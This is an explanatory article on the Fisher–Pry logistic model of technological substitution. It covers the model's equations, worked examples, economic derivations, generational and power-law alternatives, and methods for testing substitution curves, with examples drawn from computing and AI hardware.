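# Logistic substitution in computing and AI: whether new hardware and methods take over along Fisher–Pry curves, and what that implies for forecasts

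## What does the Fisher–Pry model say?

The Fisher–Pry model, published in 1971 by John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric, describes mathematically how a new technology takes a market from an old one. In the model, the new technology's share, meaning the fraction of a defined market that it holds, follows a logistic curve. This S-shaped curve rises exponentially at first, is steepest when the two technologies have equal shares, and flattens as the last buyers of the old technology switch.

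The Fisher–Pry model seems well suited to computing. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, graphics chips now do work that general-purpose processors used to do, and in artificial intelligence (AI) neural networks trained on data took over tasks that programmers had once tried to handle with hand-written rules. If such takeovers followed logistic curves, a forecaster could fit a curve to a few years of early data and project the rest. Whether they did has to be checked against data, and it is easy to get wrong because an S-curve can represent several different things.

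S-curves were in use long before Fisher and Pry published their model. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, trace the logistic function to Pierre Verhulst's work of 1838. They also credit Zvi Griliches, who showed in 1957 that hybrid corn seed displaced traditional seed along a similar S-curve in one American state after another, though the change started later in some states and took longer in others. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, added a very simple version with two parameters to estimate, and many cases that fitted it.

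### Rubber, soap and steel

Synthetic rubber in the United States is typical of the cases Fisher and Pry collected. Tyres still needed an elastic material, but it came from chemical plants instead of trees. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Peterka and Fleck, 1978), an earlier volume from the same project with the same title, reprints the full list of 17 substitutions. On the fitted curve, synthetic rubber takes 58 years to go from 10% to 90% of the market and passes the halfway mark in 1956. Detergent took under nine years to make the same gain against soap. The worst outliers in the collection are the rubber data from the Second World War, when a large effort went into supporting the substitution.

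Some of these numbers were forecasts. If synthetic rubber reached half in 1956 and takes 58 years to go from 10% to 90%, it reaches 90% in 1985, fourteen years after the paper came out. The midpoint for plastic replacing metal in cars is 1981. So part of the impressive fit comes from substitutions that were still unfinished, and at least one of them may never finish. According to UIA's *Reduction in demand for primary commodities due to technological change*, an undated encyclopedia entry, synthetics meet half of the world's rubber requirement. Fisher and Pry's figure was for the United States, so this world figure doesn't refute it by itself, but it suggests that the assumption that the new replaces the old needs checking.

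Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil list three assumptions behind the Fisher–Pry model in *The dynamics of technological substitutions*. First, many technical advances amount to one way of satisfying a need competing with another. Second, new technologies often replace old ones completely. Third, the fractional rate at which the new replaces the old is proportional to how much of the old is left, and the constant of proportionality does not change once the substitution is under way. Marchetti and Nakicenovic state that once a substitution has reached a few percent, it continues to completion along the logistic curve.

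Marchetti and Nakicenovic explain the threshold of a few percent by describing a start-up period in which outside money supports the technology more or less on faith. Its share rises fast, pauses, and then resumes growing more slowly once the industry has to pay its own way. They usually found this change of pace at 2 or 3% of the market. The threshold is a loose rule of thumb, since natural gas tended to keep its faster early pace up to as much as 10%, and oil in Germany stayed at about 1% for half a century before it took off.

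A technology that completes its takeover of one rival can later be replaced by another. Open-hearth steelmaking appears in the list three times. It replaced the older Bessemer process (midpoint 1907), then lost out to the electric arc furnace in specialty steels (midpoint 1947) and to the basic oxygen furnace (midpoint 1968).

### The equation

Write f for the new technology's share. Its proportional growth rate, (1/f) df/dt, equals a constant k times whatever share the old technology still has, 1−f. Multiplying through by f gives

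df/dt = k f(1−f)

The constant k is the substitution rate. While f is small, 1−f is close to 1, and the new technology's share grows exponentially at the rate k. The share rises fastest at f = ½, at k/4 a year. Towards the end, the old technology's remaining share decays exponentially at the same rate k. The curve is symmetrical about its midpoint, so going from 10% to 50% takes as long as going from 50% to 90%.

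The solution, with t0 for the moment at which the new technology holds half the market, is

f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t−t0)))

and a little rearranging turns it into

ln(f/(1−f)) = k(t−t0)

The left-hand side is the logit, the logarithm of the ratio of new share to old. If a takeover follows the model, its logit plotted against time is a straight line with slope k that crosses zero at t0. People usually test the model in this form because a straight line is much easier to judge by eye than an S-curve.

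The takeover time, the number of years from 10% to 90%, is 4.39/k. The logit is −ln 9, or −2.20, at 10% and +2.20 at 90%, so it must rise by 2 ln 9, or 4.39, at a rate of k a year. For American rubber, k is about 0.076 a year, and for American detergent it is about 0.50.

Anyone comparing published rates should look at the notation first. Fisher and Pry wrote the same curve with a hyperbolic tangent, f = ½[1 + tanh α(t−t0)], which makes the ratio f/(1−f) grow as e^(2α(t−t0)). Their α is half the slope of the logit line: k = 2α, and the takeover time is 2.20/α. Marchetti and Nakicenovic also use the letter α, but for the whole slope. Mixing the two puts every rate out by a factor of two. (They also quote a "time constant", the time from 1% to 50%. That one is harmless, since it comes to 4.60/k, only about 5% longer than the takeover time.)

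### A worked example

Suppose a new kind of chip holds 2% of a market in one year and 5% two years later. The logit rises from ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89 to ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. The rise is 0.947 in two years, so k is 0.474 a year, roughly the pace at which detergent displaced soap. At that rate, the logit takes another 6.2 years to reach zero, and the takeover time is 4.39/0.474, or 9.3 years.

The table shows the chip's share from the 5% reading onward. The last column naively extrapolates the early growth by multiplying the share by 2.5 every two years.

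| Years after the 5% reading | Logit | Share on the logistic curve | Share on an exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.94 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | −2.00 | 12% | 12.5% |
| 4 | −1.05 | 26% | 31% |
| 6 | −0.10 | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 0.85 | 70% | 195% |
| 10 | 1.79 | 86% | – |

The two columns are almost indistinguishable for the first two years. After eight years, the exponential gives an absurd value, while the logistic curve is still climbing. The calculation uses only two readings. Any two readings lie on a straight line, so they can't be used to test the model, and a small error in either one can shift the halfway date by years.

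### More than two competitors

The Fisher–Pry model covers exactly two technologies, but for most of the past century wood, coal, oil and gas all held significant shares of energy use. Fitting a separate logistic curve to each does not work, because the shares must add up to 100% and the curves generally will not.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic solved this problem at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, with rules that they derived from a few cases and then tested on about 300. They ordered the technologies by age. New technologies gain share logistically, and older ones already in decline lose it logistically. Only one technology saturates at a time, and it is the oldest one whose share is still growing. The analyst calculates its share by subtracting all the other shares from 1, so that share does not follow a logistic curve as it passes from growth to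 decline.

Wood, coal and oil can serve as an example, with round numbers in place of the historical ones. Wood declines and oil grows, both at a rate of 0.05 a year (IIASA's figure for world energy works out at about 0.046). Wood's share of the market falls to half in year 0, oil's share reaches half in year 60, and coal has the remaining share throughout.

| Year | Wood | Coal | Oil |
|---|---|---|---|
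| −30 | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 15 | 32% | 58% | 10% |
| 30 | 18% | 64% | 18% |
| 45 | 10% | 58% | 32% |
| 60 | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| 75 | 2% | 30% | 68% |

In year −30 oil's share is negligible, so coal's share is almost 100% minus wood's, and coal appears to be on an ordinary Fisher–Pry curve toward 100%. By year 15 coal's growth is slowing because oil is taking part of the share that wood loses, although wood is still declining as the model predicts. Coal peaks at 64% in year 30. Its logit then curves downward and approaches a straight line with slope −0.05.

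That straightening marks the end of the saturation phase. The IIASA procedure sets the end at the point after the peak where the ratio of curvature to slope in the saturating technology's logit is smallest. From there the technology declines along its own logistic curve, and the next-oldest technology becomes the remainder, taking whatever share the others leave. This change matters once a fourth technology enters. If natural gas entered in year 75, its gains would come out of oil's share, whereas they would come out of coal's if coal were still the remainder.

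A technology may never take the whole market. In the world energy data, no source ever did, and shares peaked at 60 to 70% because the next source had already arrived. Marchetti and Nakicenovic acknowledge that the model cannot predict the arrival of a new competitor. So a technology whose share follows a perfect logit line up to 40% could still reach 95% or turn back at 65%.

Second, Marchetti and Nakicenovic remark that fuels already in decline are insensitive to how fast newcomers such as nuclear power grow. This results from their assumption that declining technologies follow fixed paths, so the energy data do not establish it.

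The IIASA team fitted curves to world energy shares from 1900 to 1920 alone. The curves followed the actual shares for another half century, through a depression and a war, with an error of about seven percentage points at the end. The substitution pattern had held for more than a century, but *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) reports that in the mid-1980s it gave way to roughly constant contributions from oil, gas, coal, nuclear power and hydropower. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had expected coal to be phased out fairly rapidly.

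### Share, total use, performance, research volume

Peterka and Fleck stress that the regularity is in shares and not in total output, which outside events disrupt. In Germany, two wars, a depression and partition made total energy consumption rise and fall, while each fuel's share changed comparatively little. Besides share, people draw S-curves for three other quantities, including total use, and all four come up constantly in computing.

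In computing, the share might be the fraction of servers sold this year that contain a GPU (a chip first made for graphics, which runs many simple calculations side by side). The analyst has to specify what the share is a fraction of, because the GPU's share of servers sold will generally be higher than its share of servers in use, since old servers stay in use for years. Its share of money spent or of calculations done may be different again. Any of these shares has a ceiling of 1, so the model doesn't have to estimate the ceiling and needs only two parameters.

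Total use would be the number of GPUs at work in the world's data centres. It has no known ceiling, and it can move in the opposite direction from share. If a market grows from 100 units sold to 140 in a year while the old chip's share drops from 90% to 80%, sales of the old chip rise by 24%, from 90 units to 112.

Performance is what the technology can do, such as how many calculations a chip completes in a second or how long a piece of work an AI system can finish unaided. The Fisher–Pry equation does not include it. Dattee and colleagues criticise the classical models of diffusion for treating the innovation as static, with no developments in price or performance. Performance can also follow an S-curve, but then the ceiling L is a third unknown. Performance grows at the rate k(1 − p/L), where p is its current level. If p is 5, the rate is 0.95k with a ceiling of 100 and 0.995k with a ceiling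 of 1,000, a difference too small to detect through ordinary measurement noise. Early data are therefore of very little use for predicting where a performance curve will level off. Performance can also keep improving after a takeover is complete. Transistors had replaced vacuum tubes in new computers by the 1960s, and the performance of transistor-based machines went on rising for decades.

(Scores on a fixed test are a trap here. The fraction of questions that an AI system answers correctly cannot exceed 1, so it will often trace a tidy S whatever the underlying ability is doing. The ceiling belongs to the test.)

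Research volume is the amount of work on a technology, such as the number of papers published each year on a certain kind of neural network. It tends to grow with the field as a whole, so the count may rise even as the technology's share of attention falls. Research volume can also fall while use grows, because researchers write about a technique while it is unsettled, and once it is routine they may use it without naming it in the title. A peak in papers could therefore mean either that the method has failed or that it has become standard.

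### Paradigm, method and version

The remaining choice is whether to count a paradigm, a method or a version as one technology. A paradigm is a basic way of building computers or AI systems, such as vacuum tubes or deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). Many products and versions succeed one another within a paradigm. A method is a technique within a paradigm. Deep learning's methods include the convolutional network, long the standard tool for recognising images, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A version is a particular release, such as GPT-4, GPT-5 or one year's model of a GPU.

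A Fisher–Pry curve may fit at one level and not at another. A single company can withdraw an old version overnight, cutting its share from 90% to zero without an S-curve, whereas a change of method usually depends on thousands of separate decisions by people who build things. Also, if ten versions of a chip each rise and fall on their own schedule, the share of the whole family is the sum of their shares, and a sum of logistic curves is generally not logistic.

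The grouping of fuels also mattered in the IIASA energy work. Statistics usually lump hard coal and lignite together as one declining fuel. When Marchetti and Nakicenovic separated them for West Germany, lignite had its own trend, which they projected would carry it past hard coal in the late 1980s. Leaving wood out of the world data, however, changed the curves for the other fuels by no more than a few percent of the market. Redrawing the boundaries and refitting the curves shows which boundaries matter.

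## Why would market shares follow a logistic curve, and when would they not?

A logistic takeover requires very little. Suppose that sales of the new technology grow at a rate r1 and sales of the old one at a rate r2. The ratio of new share to old is the same as the ratio of new sales to old sales, since the size of the market cancels out. The logarithm of that ratio is the logit, so the logit rises at the rate

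d/dt ln(f/(1−f)) = r1 − r2

If the gap between the two growth rates is constant, the logit of the share is a straight line over time, so the share follows a logistic curve with substitution rate k = r1 − r2.

For the curve to be logistic, only the gap k between the two technologies' growth rates has to stay constant. A recession that lowers both rates by the same amount leaves k unchanged, which may be why German fuel shares moved fairly smoothly while total energy consumption rose and fell sharply. If the whole market grows at a steady rate g, both rates must fall as the new technology's share f rises, with the new technology growing at g + k(1−f) and the old one at g − kf. The new technology's growth therefore slows even when the takeover is on course. With g at 0.1 and k at 0.4, it starts at nearly 0.5 a year, falls to 0.3 by the time the technology holds half the market, and ends up at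 the market's rate of 0.1.

The equation holds by definition for any two growth rates, including ones whose gap changes every year, so it doesn't explain why market shares would follow a logistic curve. An explanation has to give a reason for the gap to stay the same for ten or fifty years.

### Growth out of profits

Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, found a reason in the way producers pay for expansion. A producer's profit on each unit is the market price minus the cost c of making it. The capacity to make one more unit a year takes an amount of capital a. If the producer puts all of its profit into new capacity, output grows at the rate

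(price − c) / a

Now suppose that the old and new technologies sell at the same price and need the same capital per unit. Subtracting one growth rate from the other gives

k = (c_old − c_new) / a

The market price, which is very hard to forecast, drops out of the formula. If a unit of yearly capacity costs $1,000 and the new technology saves $100 a year on each unit, k is 0.1 and the takeover time is 44 years. If the capacity costs $250, the same saving gives a k of 0.4 and a takeover time of 11 years. Industries that need a lot of capital for each unit of output should therefore change slowly, as the energy industry did.

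The derivation makes the strong assumption that an established technology pays for its own growth, with outside money averaging zero over the long run. Peterka accepts that no technology can fund its own start, so the equation applies only after the start-up period. A shrinking technology saves capital by not replacing worn-out equipment, which works as long as its output falls no faster than the equipment wears out. If buyers will pay extra for quality, Peterka subtracts the premium from the product's cost, so an electronic watch can displace a mechanical one that is cheaper to make.

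Year-to-year fluctuations in costs have little effect on the logistic curve, because the logit adds up the advantage over time and good years offset bad ones. A lasting trend in the advantage would make market shares depart from the curve. Peterka suggested, as a plausible guess without measurements, that experience lowers both production costs and capital costs, so their ratio might stay roughly constant once a technology was well established.

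Peterka did test what happens when the two technologies need different amounts of capital. The logit line bends, but in his calculations it stays close to straight between 10% and 90% even if one technology needs twice as much capital as the other. His real-world example is diesel locomotives in the United States, which went from 1.4% of all locomotives at the end of 1939 to 97% at the end of 1959. He could fit this path by assuming that one kind of locomotive needed 1.56 times as much capital as the other. He judged the Fisher–Pry model to be still a reasonable approximation within the takeover period.

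A forecaster might have been less happy with it. In the locomotive counts that Peterka reprints, the logit rises at about 0.26 a year from 1941 to 1947, 0.40 from 1947 to 1955, and 0.52 over the last four years. Extending the line from 1941–1947 puts the halfway mark in mid-1954, but diesels passed it in the spring of 1952. (The slow stretch also includes most of the war, so unequal capital needs aren't the only possible explanation.)

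Peterka hoped to calculate k from costs before there was any data on a takeover. He tried this for nuclear power, using two German cost assessments and running the model to 2050. The assessments gave quite different parameters, but the resulting curves differed less than he had expected, which he took as evidence that substitution is a very stable process. This evidence is weak because both runs keep nuclear power's relative costs fixed for 77 years and so don't test what happens if those costs change.

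### Outside capital and worn-out machines

The nuclear engineer Spinrad (1980), in *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters*, objected that Peterka had described a planned economy. In Peterka's model, no money enters the industry from elsewhere or leaves it, and the price is just high enough to pay for expansion. Planners could set such prices, but in a market economy investors move money towards whatever industry pays best.

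The assumption forces the return on capital to equal the industry's growth rate. Faster growth therefore raises the cost of capital in the model, which puts technologies with high building costs at a greater disadvantage. In practice, though, a fast-growing industry can usually attract capital easily.

Spinrad used an invented electricity system to see how much difference this makes. One type of power plant was cheap to build and expensive to run, at $174 per kilowatt-year before any charge for growth. Another was expensive to build and cheap to run, at $155. On Peterka's assumptions, with the industry growing at 2.5% a year, the prices come to about $237 and $231 respectively, and the cheap-to-run plant slowly wins. If the industry grows at 7.5% and the plants stay the same, the prices come to $292 and $321, and the cheap-to-run plant loses.

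Spinrad also argued that investors do not put all their money into the best technology at once because they trust what others have tried. A technology's growth therefore depends on its economic attractiveness multiplied by the amount already in use, which produces a gradual S-curve without requiring firms to finance themselves. He built two alternatives to Peterka's model on this principle, one ranking technologies by cost and the other by price. Both have the same mathematical form as Peterka's model, but their speeds are very different. In the fast-growing industry, the cheap-to-run plant takes over very quickly in the cost version, while its share barely moves in the price version.

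Spinrad said that invented examples are no check against reality. His exercise still shows that several economic mechanisms lead to nearly the same curve, so an analyst can't tell from a good logistic fit which one is at work. Although the curve's shape is easy to derive, its rate is hard to determine.

In their simplest form, Spinrad's market versions implied that shares would never change in an industry with no growth. He fixed this by including replacement. When a machine wears out, its owner has to choose again, and may choose the new technology even if the market isn't growing.

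Mercure (2013), in *An age structured demographic theory of technological change*, makes replacement the foundation. He treats machines as a population with births and deaths. Machines survive for a certain time, and the profits from selling them pay for more factories and workers, which allow more births. With S for a technology's share, his equation for any number of rivals is

dS_i/dt = Σ_j α_ij S_i S_j

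With two technologies this is the Fisher–Pry equation. The larger the old technology's share, the more old machines come up for replacement, and the larger the new technology's share, the more factories there are to supply the replacements, so the rate of substitution depends on the product of the two shares. The rates α depend on how long machines last and how fast the industry can expand. Mercure aimed to estimate them from such facts because fitted rates are reliable only for takeovers that have already happened. He also explains that preferences alone aren't enough, because standard models of consumer choice assume that everyone has full information and access to every option, which would make diffusion instantaneous.

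The lifetime of existing machines limits how fast a new technology can replace them. If machines last τ years on average and nobody scraps them early, the old stock can shrink by at most a fraction 1/τ a year. In a fleet growing at a rate g, the substitution rate for machines in use can't stay above g + 1/τ. For servers that last five years, in a fleet growing at 0.2 a year, the limit is 0.4, so takeover takes at least 11 years. The new technology's share of *sales* can rise much faster.

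Owners can exceed the limit by scrapping machines that still work. The American steam fleet fell from 2,608 locomotives to 871 between 1957 and 1959, far faster than locomotives wear out. This decline also violates Peterka's condition about shrinking technologies, although he chose the example himself.

### An advantage that grows

A steady advantage is plausible for coal and oil, but computer hardware improves so quickly that a new type of chip may pull further ahead every year, which would raise k.

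A chip with 2% of the market has a logit of −3.89. If its advantage stays constant at 0.4 a year, it reaches 50% after 3.89/0.4, or 9.7 years. If the advantage instead starts at 0.4 a year and rises by 0.2 each year, the logit rises by 0.4t + 0.1t² after t years, and the chip reaches 50% after 4.6 years.

| Years after the 2% reading | Share with constant advantage | Share with growing advantage |
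|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 6% |
| 4 | 9% | 33% |
| 6 | 18% | 89% |
| 8 | 33% | 99.7% |

The takeover time drops from 11 years to 3.5. The curve still looks like an S but is no longer symmetrical. The chip takes 2.0 years to go from 10% to 50% and 1.5 years from 50% to 90%. A straight logit line drawn through the first two years of the growing case would reach 50% after 6.5 years, about two years too late.

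*Technological Learning, Technological Substitution, and Technological Change* (Robinson, 1980) describes a mechanism that could make the advantage grow. A learning curve relates a measure of performance, such as cost per unit, to accumulated experience, such as total units made. Suppose each doubling of total output cuts the cost per unit by 20%. If one million units of a new technology have been made, making another million cuts its cost by 20%. The same extra million cuts the old technology's cost by about 0.3% if a hundred million units of it have already been made. Lower costs allow lower prices, which bring more sales, more investment and more experience.

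Robinson's argument is hard to reconcile with Peterka's guess that the cost ratio stays steady, but both could be right at different stages. While the new technology is doubling its total output every year or two, its advantage should grow. Once its learning curve flattens, the advantage stops growing, and the logit line straightens out if the costs of the two technologies have settled at different levels. Peterka's formula also implies a limit, because the saving c_old − c_new can never exceed c_old. Near that limit, k can rise much further only if capacity gets cheaper.

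The starting cost matters as much as the rate of learning. A technology whose first units cost ten times as much as the established product loses money, can't attract investment and never gets the experience it needs to lower its costs, unless it finds buyers willing to pay more. Plastics, for example, started out as substitutes for expensive materials such as whalebone and tortoiseshell. The level at which costs settle matters too. Robinson puts the eventual advantage of computers over calculation by hand in powers of ten, whereas mechanical fruit picking ended up not much better than picking by hand and spread mainly where labour was expensive.

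Products also become more attractive with experience. Buyers learn to use them, makers adapt them, and supporting infrastructure appears, as roads did for cars. In Robinson's simulations, this had a stronger effect than falling production costs. It raised demand faster than supply, which kept prices and profits high, while cheaper production tended to flood the market and squeeze profits. She presents only one historical series alongside the model, on the cost and spread of electricity in American homes, and it illustrates the model but does not test it. She calls the behaviour consistent with logistic growth, but an advantage that grows over time produces an S-curve of a different shape.

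### New generations and new buyers

Computing products usually arrive in generations, and a new generation often attracts people who never bought the last one. In 1987 John Norton and Frank Bass combined the two effects in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution*. They built on Bass's 1969 model of a single new product, which Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, write as

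dF/dt = (1−F)(p + qF)

Here F is the fraction of eventual buyers who have adopted the product, p is the rate at which people adopt it on their own, and q measures how strongly existing users influence the rest. If p is zero, this is the Fisher–Pry equation with k = q, although F is still a fraction of eventual buyers rather than a share taken from a rival.

For two generations, the Norton–Bass model gives sales of

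S1 = b1 F(t1) [1 − F(t2)]

S2 = F(t2) [b2 + b1 F(t1)]

where t1 and t2 are the years since each generation's launch. The constant b1 is the level that the first generation's sales would eventually reach on their own (the number of buyers times how often each one buys), and b2 is the extra market that the second generation opens up. The amount b1 F(t1) F(t2) disappears from the first line and reappears in the second: these are the buyers who switch. Total sales are b1 F(t1) + b2 F(t2). A third generation takes buyers from the second in the same way, multiplying S2 by 1 − F(t3), and its own sales are F(t3) times the sum of b3 and everything the second generation would otherwise have sold.

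Let b1 and b2 both be 100, and suppose the first generation is halfway through its own diffusion, selling 50 units a year, when the second arrives. When F(t1) has reached 0.8 and F(t2) has reached 0.3, the first generation sells 56 units a year and the second sells 54. The first generation's share has fallen from 100% to 51%, but its sales have risen from 50 to 56 units a year.

In a growing market, sales of an old technology can keep rising while a new one replaces it, so record sales of an old chip don't rule out its replacement. In a Fisher–Pry takeover, the old technology's sales grow at a rate of g − kf, where g is the market's growth rate, k is the substitution rate and f is the new technology's share. Sales of the old technology therefore peak when f reaches g/k, which is 25% if g is 0.1 and k is 0.4. Peterka gives the example of Japan, where sales of soap and detergent both grew between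 1950 and 1957, during a takeover that Fisher and Pry counted among their successes.

Are the shares in the Norton–Bass model logistic? Only after a while. If the first generation has finished spreading, the ratio of new share to old is

S2/S1 = (1 + b2/b1) × [p/(p+q)] × (e^((p+q)t2) − 1)

The −1 makes the logit rise steeply just after launch. Once the exponential is large, the logit follows a straight line with slope p + q. With p at 0.02 and q at 0.4, the slope is 1.2 a year one year after launch and 0.48 after five years, and it approaches 0.42. Extrapolating from early data would therefore greatly overestimate the speed of the takeover.

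The model uses the same p and q for every generation, an assumption that keeps it simple and that critics can test. Norton and Bass tested its forecasts by estimating the parameters from part of their data and projecting later shipments. Memory chips became its best-known application. According to Langrené and colleagues, Bass and Bass pointed out in 2001 that the model combines first and repeat purchases, which makes it hard to work out how many people are using each generation.

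### Power laws in phones, cars, apps and science

The derivations so far assume exponential growth. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2017; final journal version 2019) tested whether new products do grow exponentially. Its best data came from a Northern European phone company, which recorded the handsets of 3.6 million people daily from 2006 to 2014. The paper also used monthly sales of 126 car models in North America, daily downloads of 2,672 popular iPhone apps, and the publication records of 246,630 scientists moving among 6,399 fields.

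For each product, the researchers compared exponential and logistic curves with a power law, in which the cumulative number of adopters grows as t^η, where t is the time since launch and η is a constant that differs between products. They looked only at early growth, which meant the first six months for a handset and the first eighteen years for a scientific field. The power law fitted better for 98.6% of handsets, 83.5% of cars, 79.6% of apps and 74.1% of fields. To check their method, they ran it on 168 flu outbreaks, where they expected exponential growth, and the exponential generally fitted best.

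A power law can fit early growth better than an exponential does and still not fit it well. Jin and colleagues found that between 27% and 38% of the products in each group followed a power law very closely (R² of at least 0.99). The evidence that early growth is usually not exponential is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is usually a power law.

The handset records let them look for a cause. The probability that someone switched to a particular handset rose in proportion to the number of people who already had it, and it also depended on how well that handset suited owners of the old one. So far this resembles the ordinary logistic story. But the probability also fell in inverse proportion to the handset's age. New models kept arriving at a steady rate, so a handset that had been out for twice as long faced about twice as many newer alternatives. Putting the three effects together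 gives the number of users as

N(t) = h t^η e^(−t/τ)

where h reflects the initial excitement and τ here sets how quickly the handset becomes obsolete. Users grow as a power law at first, peak at t = ητ, and then decline.

Under a power law the growth rate is η/t, so it falls from the start. While a product's share is small, its logit rises at almost the same rate as the logarithm of the share, so the logit curve flattens early. Suppose a product has 0.5% of a market after one year and the ratio of its share to the rest grows as t^1.5. After two years it has 1.4%. A straight logit line through those two points predicts 50% shortly after year six, when the actual share would be 7%.

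This finding doesn't apply directly to graphics chips or neural networks, because Jin and colleagues counted cumulative adopters of single products among hundreds of rivals, while the Fisher–Pry model describes one technology's share against another's. Each smartphone model can follow a power law and fade within a few years while smartphones as a group replace older phones along a quite different curve, because new models keep joining the group. The researchers also left out marketing and promotions, and they say they can't yet tell how far the results extend beyond the four systems they studied. The finding is most worrying for anyone forecasting the share of one chip model or one version of an AI system from its first few months.

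### When to expect a logistic takeover

For market shares to follow a logistic curve, the technologies have to be true rivals, so that a buyer who takes one does without the other. The flying shuttle and the spinning jenny instead helped each other. Robinson cites the historian David Landes, who described how faster weaving created demand for faster spinning, which in turn increased the pressure to improve weaving. Technologies that help each other can grow together indefinitely, and their shares may settle anywhere. The same problem arises when an AI method uses its supposed rival as a component. Shares may also depart from the curve when there is a third rival, because a technology's share may peak and fall well before it reaches 1. Mercure mentions Frank Geels's criticism that the classic curve for cars replacing horses leaves out electric trams and bicycles, which influenced the change.

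The advantage also has to stay steady over time and be about the same for all buyers. The logit line bends upward if the advantage grows and downward if it fades. If 30% of buyers have no reason to switch, the share levels off at 70% and the logit at 0.85. This ceiling is very hard to see in advance because the logit line hardly bends while the share is below 20%.

For market shares to follow a logistic curve, many buyers have to decide separately. They can influence one another, as they do in the Bass model, but they can't all switch at once. If a new technology has 10% of the market and a single company that accounts for 30% of purchases switches to it overnight, the technology's share jumps to 40%. The logit rises by 1.79, as much as it would in four and a half years at a k of 0.4. A few decisions like that turn the curve into a series of jumps, and the fitted slope then depends on which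 jumps the analyst includes.

Finally, a logistic curve requires supply to keep up with demand. If factories can add only a fixed number of units each year in a market of constant size, the share rises in a straight line, say by five points a year. The logit then rises by 0.75 in the year the share goes from 5% to 10%, by 0.20 from 45% to 50%, and by 0.75 again from 90% to 95%. An analyst who saw the slower rise in the middle might conclude that buyers were losing interest when they were actually waiting for supply.

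## How is a takeover tested, and how early can it be forecast?

Growing advantages, buyers who never switch and supply shortages all bend the logit line, so anyone with enough years of market-share data can look for these effects. The usual order is to define the market, choose a unit, compute the logits, fit a straight line, check for bends, try other curves, and predict data not used in the fit. How the market is defined and which unit is chosen can decide the result.

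### Market, unit and line

The analyst first has to decide which purchases count and which products compete for them. A chip designed to train neural networks could hold 90% of the market for training hardware but 2% of the market for all processors. The analyst should make this choice before plotting anything, because someone who tries enough market definitions will eventually find one that gives a straight line.

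The next choice is the unit used to measure share, because different units can give very different figures that are all correct, and any of them might be reported. Suppose a new chip costs ten times as much as the old one and does fifty times as many calculations. When it makes up 5% of the units sold, it brings in 34% of the revenue and provides 72% of the new computing power.

As long as the new chip costs ten times as much as the old one, the ratio of new to old revenue is ten times the ratio of units. The revenue logit is then the unit logit plus ln 10, or 2.30, and both lines have the same slope. At a substitution rate k of 0.4 a year, revenue reaches the halfway mark 5.8 years before units do, and computing power reaches it 9.8 years before units. In computing, though, such ratios rarely stay constant. If the new chip's lead in calculations grows by 20% a year, the logit for computing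 power rises 0.18 a year faster than the logit for units, so the takeover is faster when measured in computing power, as well as reaching halfway at a different date.

An error of one percentage point in the measured share moves the logit by only 0.04 when the share is 50%, but by 0.4 to 0.7 when the share is 2%. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, treats both points as equally reliable, so the analyst should give the early points less weight.

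The other problem is that yearly shares are not independent. A technology that is above its trend this year will probably be above it next year too, so twenty yearly shares contain less information than twenty separate experiments would. *On a family of data-based transformed models useful in forecasting technological substitutions* (1987) rejects ordinary least squares for substitution data for this reason. In *Modeling new product sales; an application of cointegration analysis*, the econometrician Franses (1994) warns that when a series has a drifting average, a t-ratio of −2.1, which would normally count as significant, can be insignificant.

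### Why a good fit proves little

In the earlier example, a chip's advantage started at 0.4 a year and rose by 0.2 each year. After eight years its logit is climbing at 2.0 a year, five times the initial rate, which seriously violates the Fisher–Pry model. But a straight line fitted to the nine yearly logits still has an R² (the fraction of the variation that the line accounts for) of 0.97.

The residuals, meaning the gaps between the actual logits and the line, are much more informative. The first two are positive, the next five are negative and the last two are positive. An upward bend produces this pattern, and random errors rarely would. The opposite pattern suggests a fading advantage or a ceiling below 100%.

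R² is even less useful for cumulative series, such as total units sold to date, because almost any smooth rising curve will fit them well. A running total cannot fall, and each value includes all the earlier ones. If a chip sells 100,000 units a year for nine years and 50,000 in the tenth, yearly sales have halved, but the running total is only 5% lower than if sales had held steady.

The forecaster Theodore Modis once suggested to Marchetti that anything that grows will fit a logistic curve. Marchetti agreed: "Anything that begins and ends an existence will fit a logistic." In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) takes the remark as a provocation. But he admits that, of the 15,000 to 20,000 fits he had made by then, some excellent ones gave forecasts that later data disproved.

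So the logistic curve has to beat something. Its usual rival is the Gompertz curve, which Franses writes as

dX/dt = gX(ln a − ln X)

where X is sales, a is the ceiling and g is a constant. For a share, a is 1. The Gompertz curve is steepest at 37% of the ceiling, not 50%, and it spends longer levelling off than taking off. It has a straight-line test of its own: −ln(−ln f) plotted against time.

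The choice between a logistic and a Gompertz curve greatly affects early forecasts. In the earlier example, where a chip goes from 2% to 5% in two years, the logistic curve reaches 50% after another 6 years and 90% after another 11. The Gompertz curve through the same readings takes another 11 years to reach 50% and another 25 to reach 90%.

Past cases don't settle which curve to use. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, reviews comparisons that point both ways. In one of them, the logistic curve was better for mobile phones and tractors in the United States, and the Gompertz curve was better for cars in the Netherlands and for jobs in computer-aided software engineering. Wagenvoort favours a more flexible equation, the Bertalanffy–Richards curve,

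dQ/dt = kQ[1 − (Q/L)^β]

where Q is the amount in use, L is the ceiling and β sets the asymmetry. With β at 1 it is the logistic curve, and as β shrinks toward zero its shape approaches the Gompertz curve. Across 120 historical technologies, a β of about ⅔ gave the best predictions. That puts the steepest point at 46% of the ceiling, so the typical technology in the collection is only mildly lopsided.

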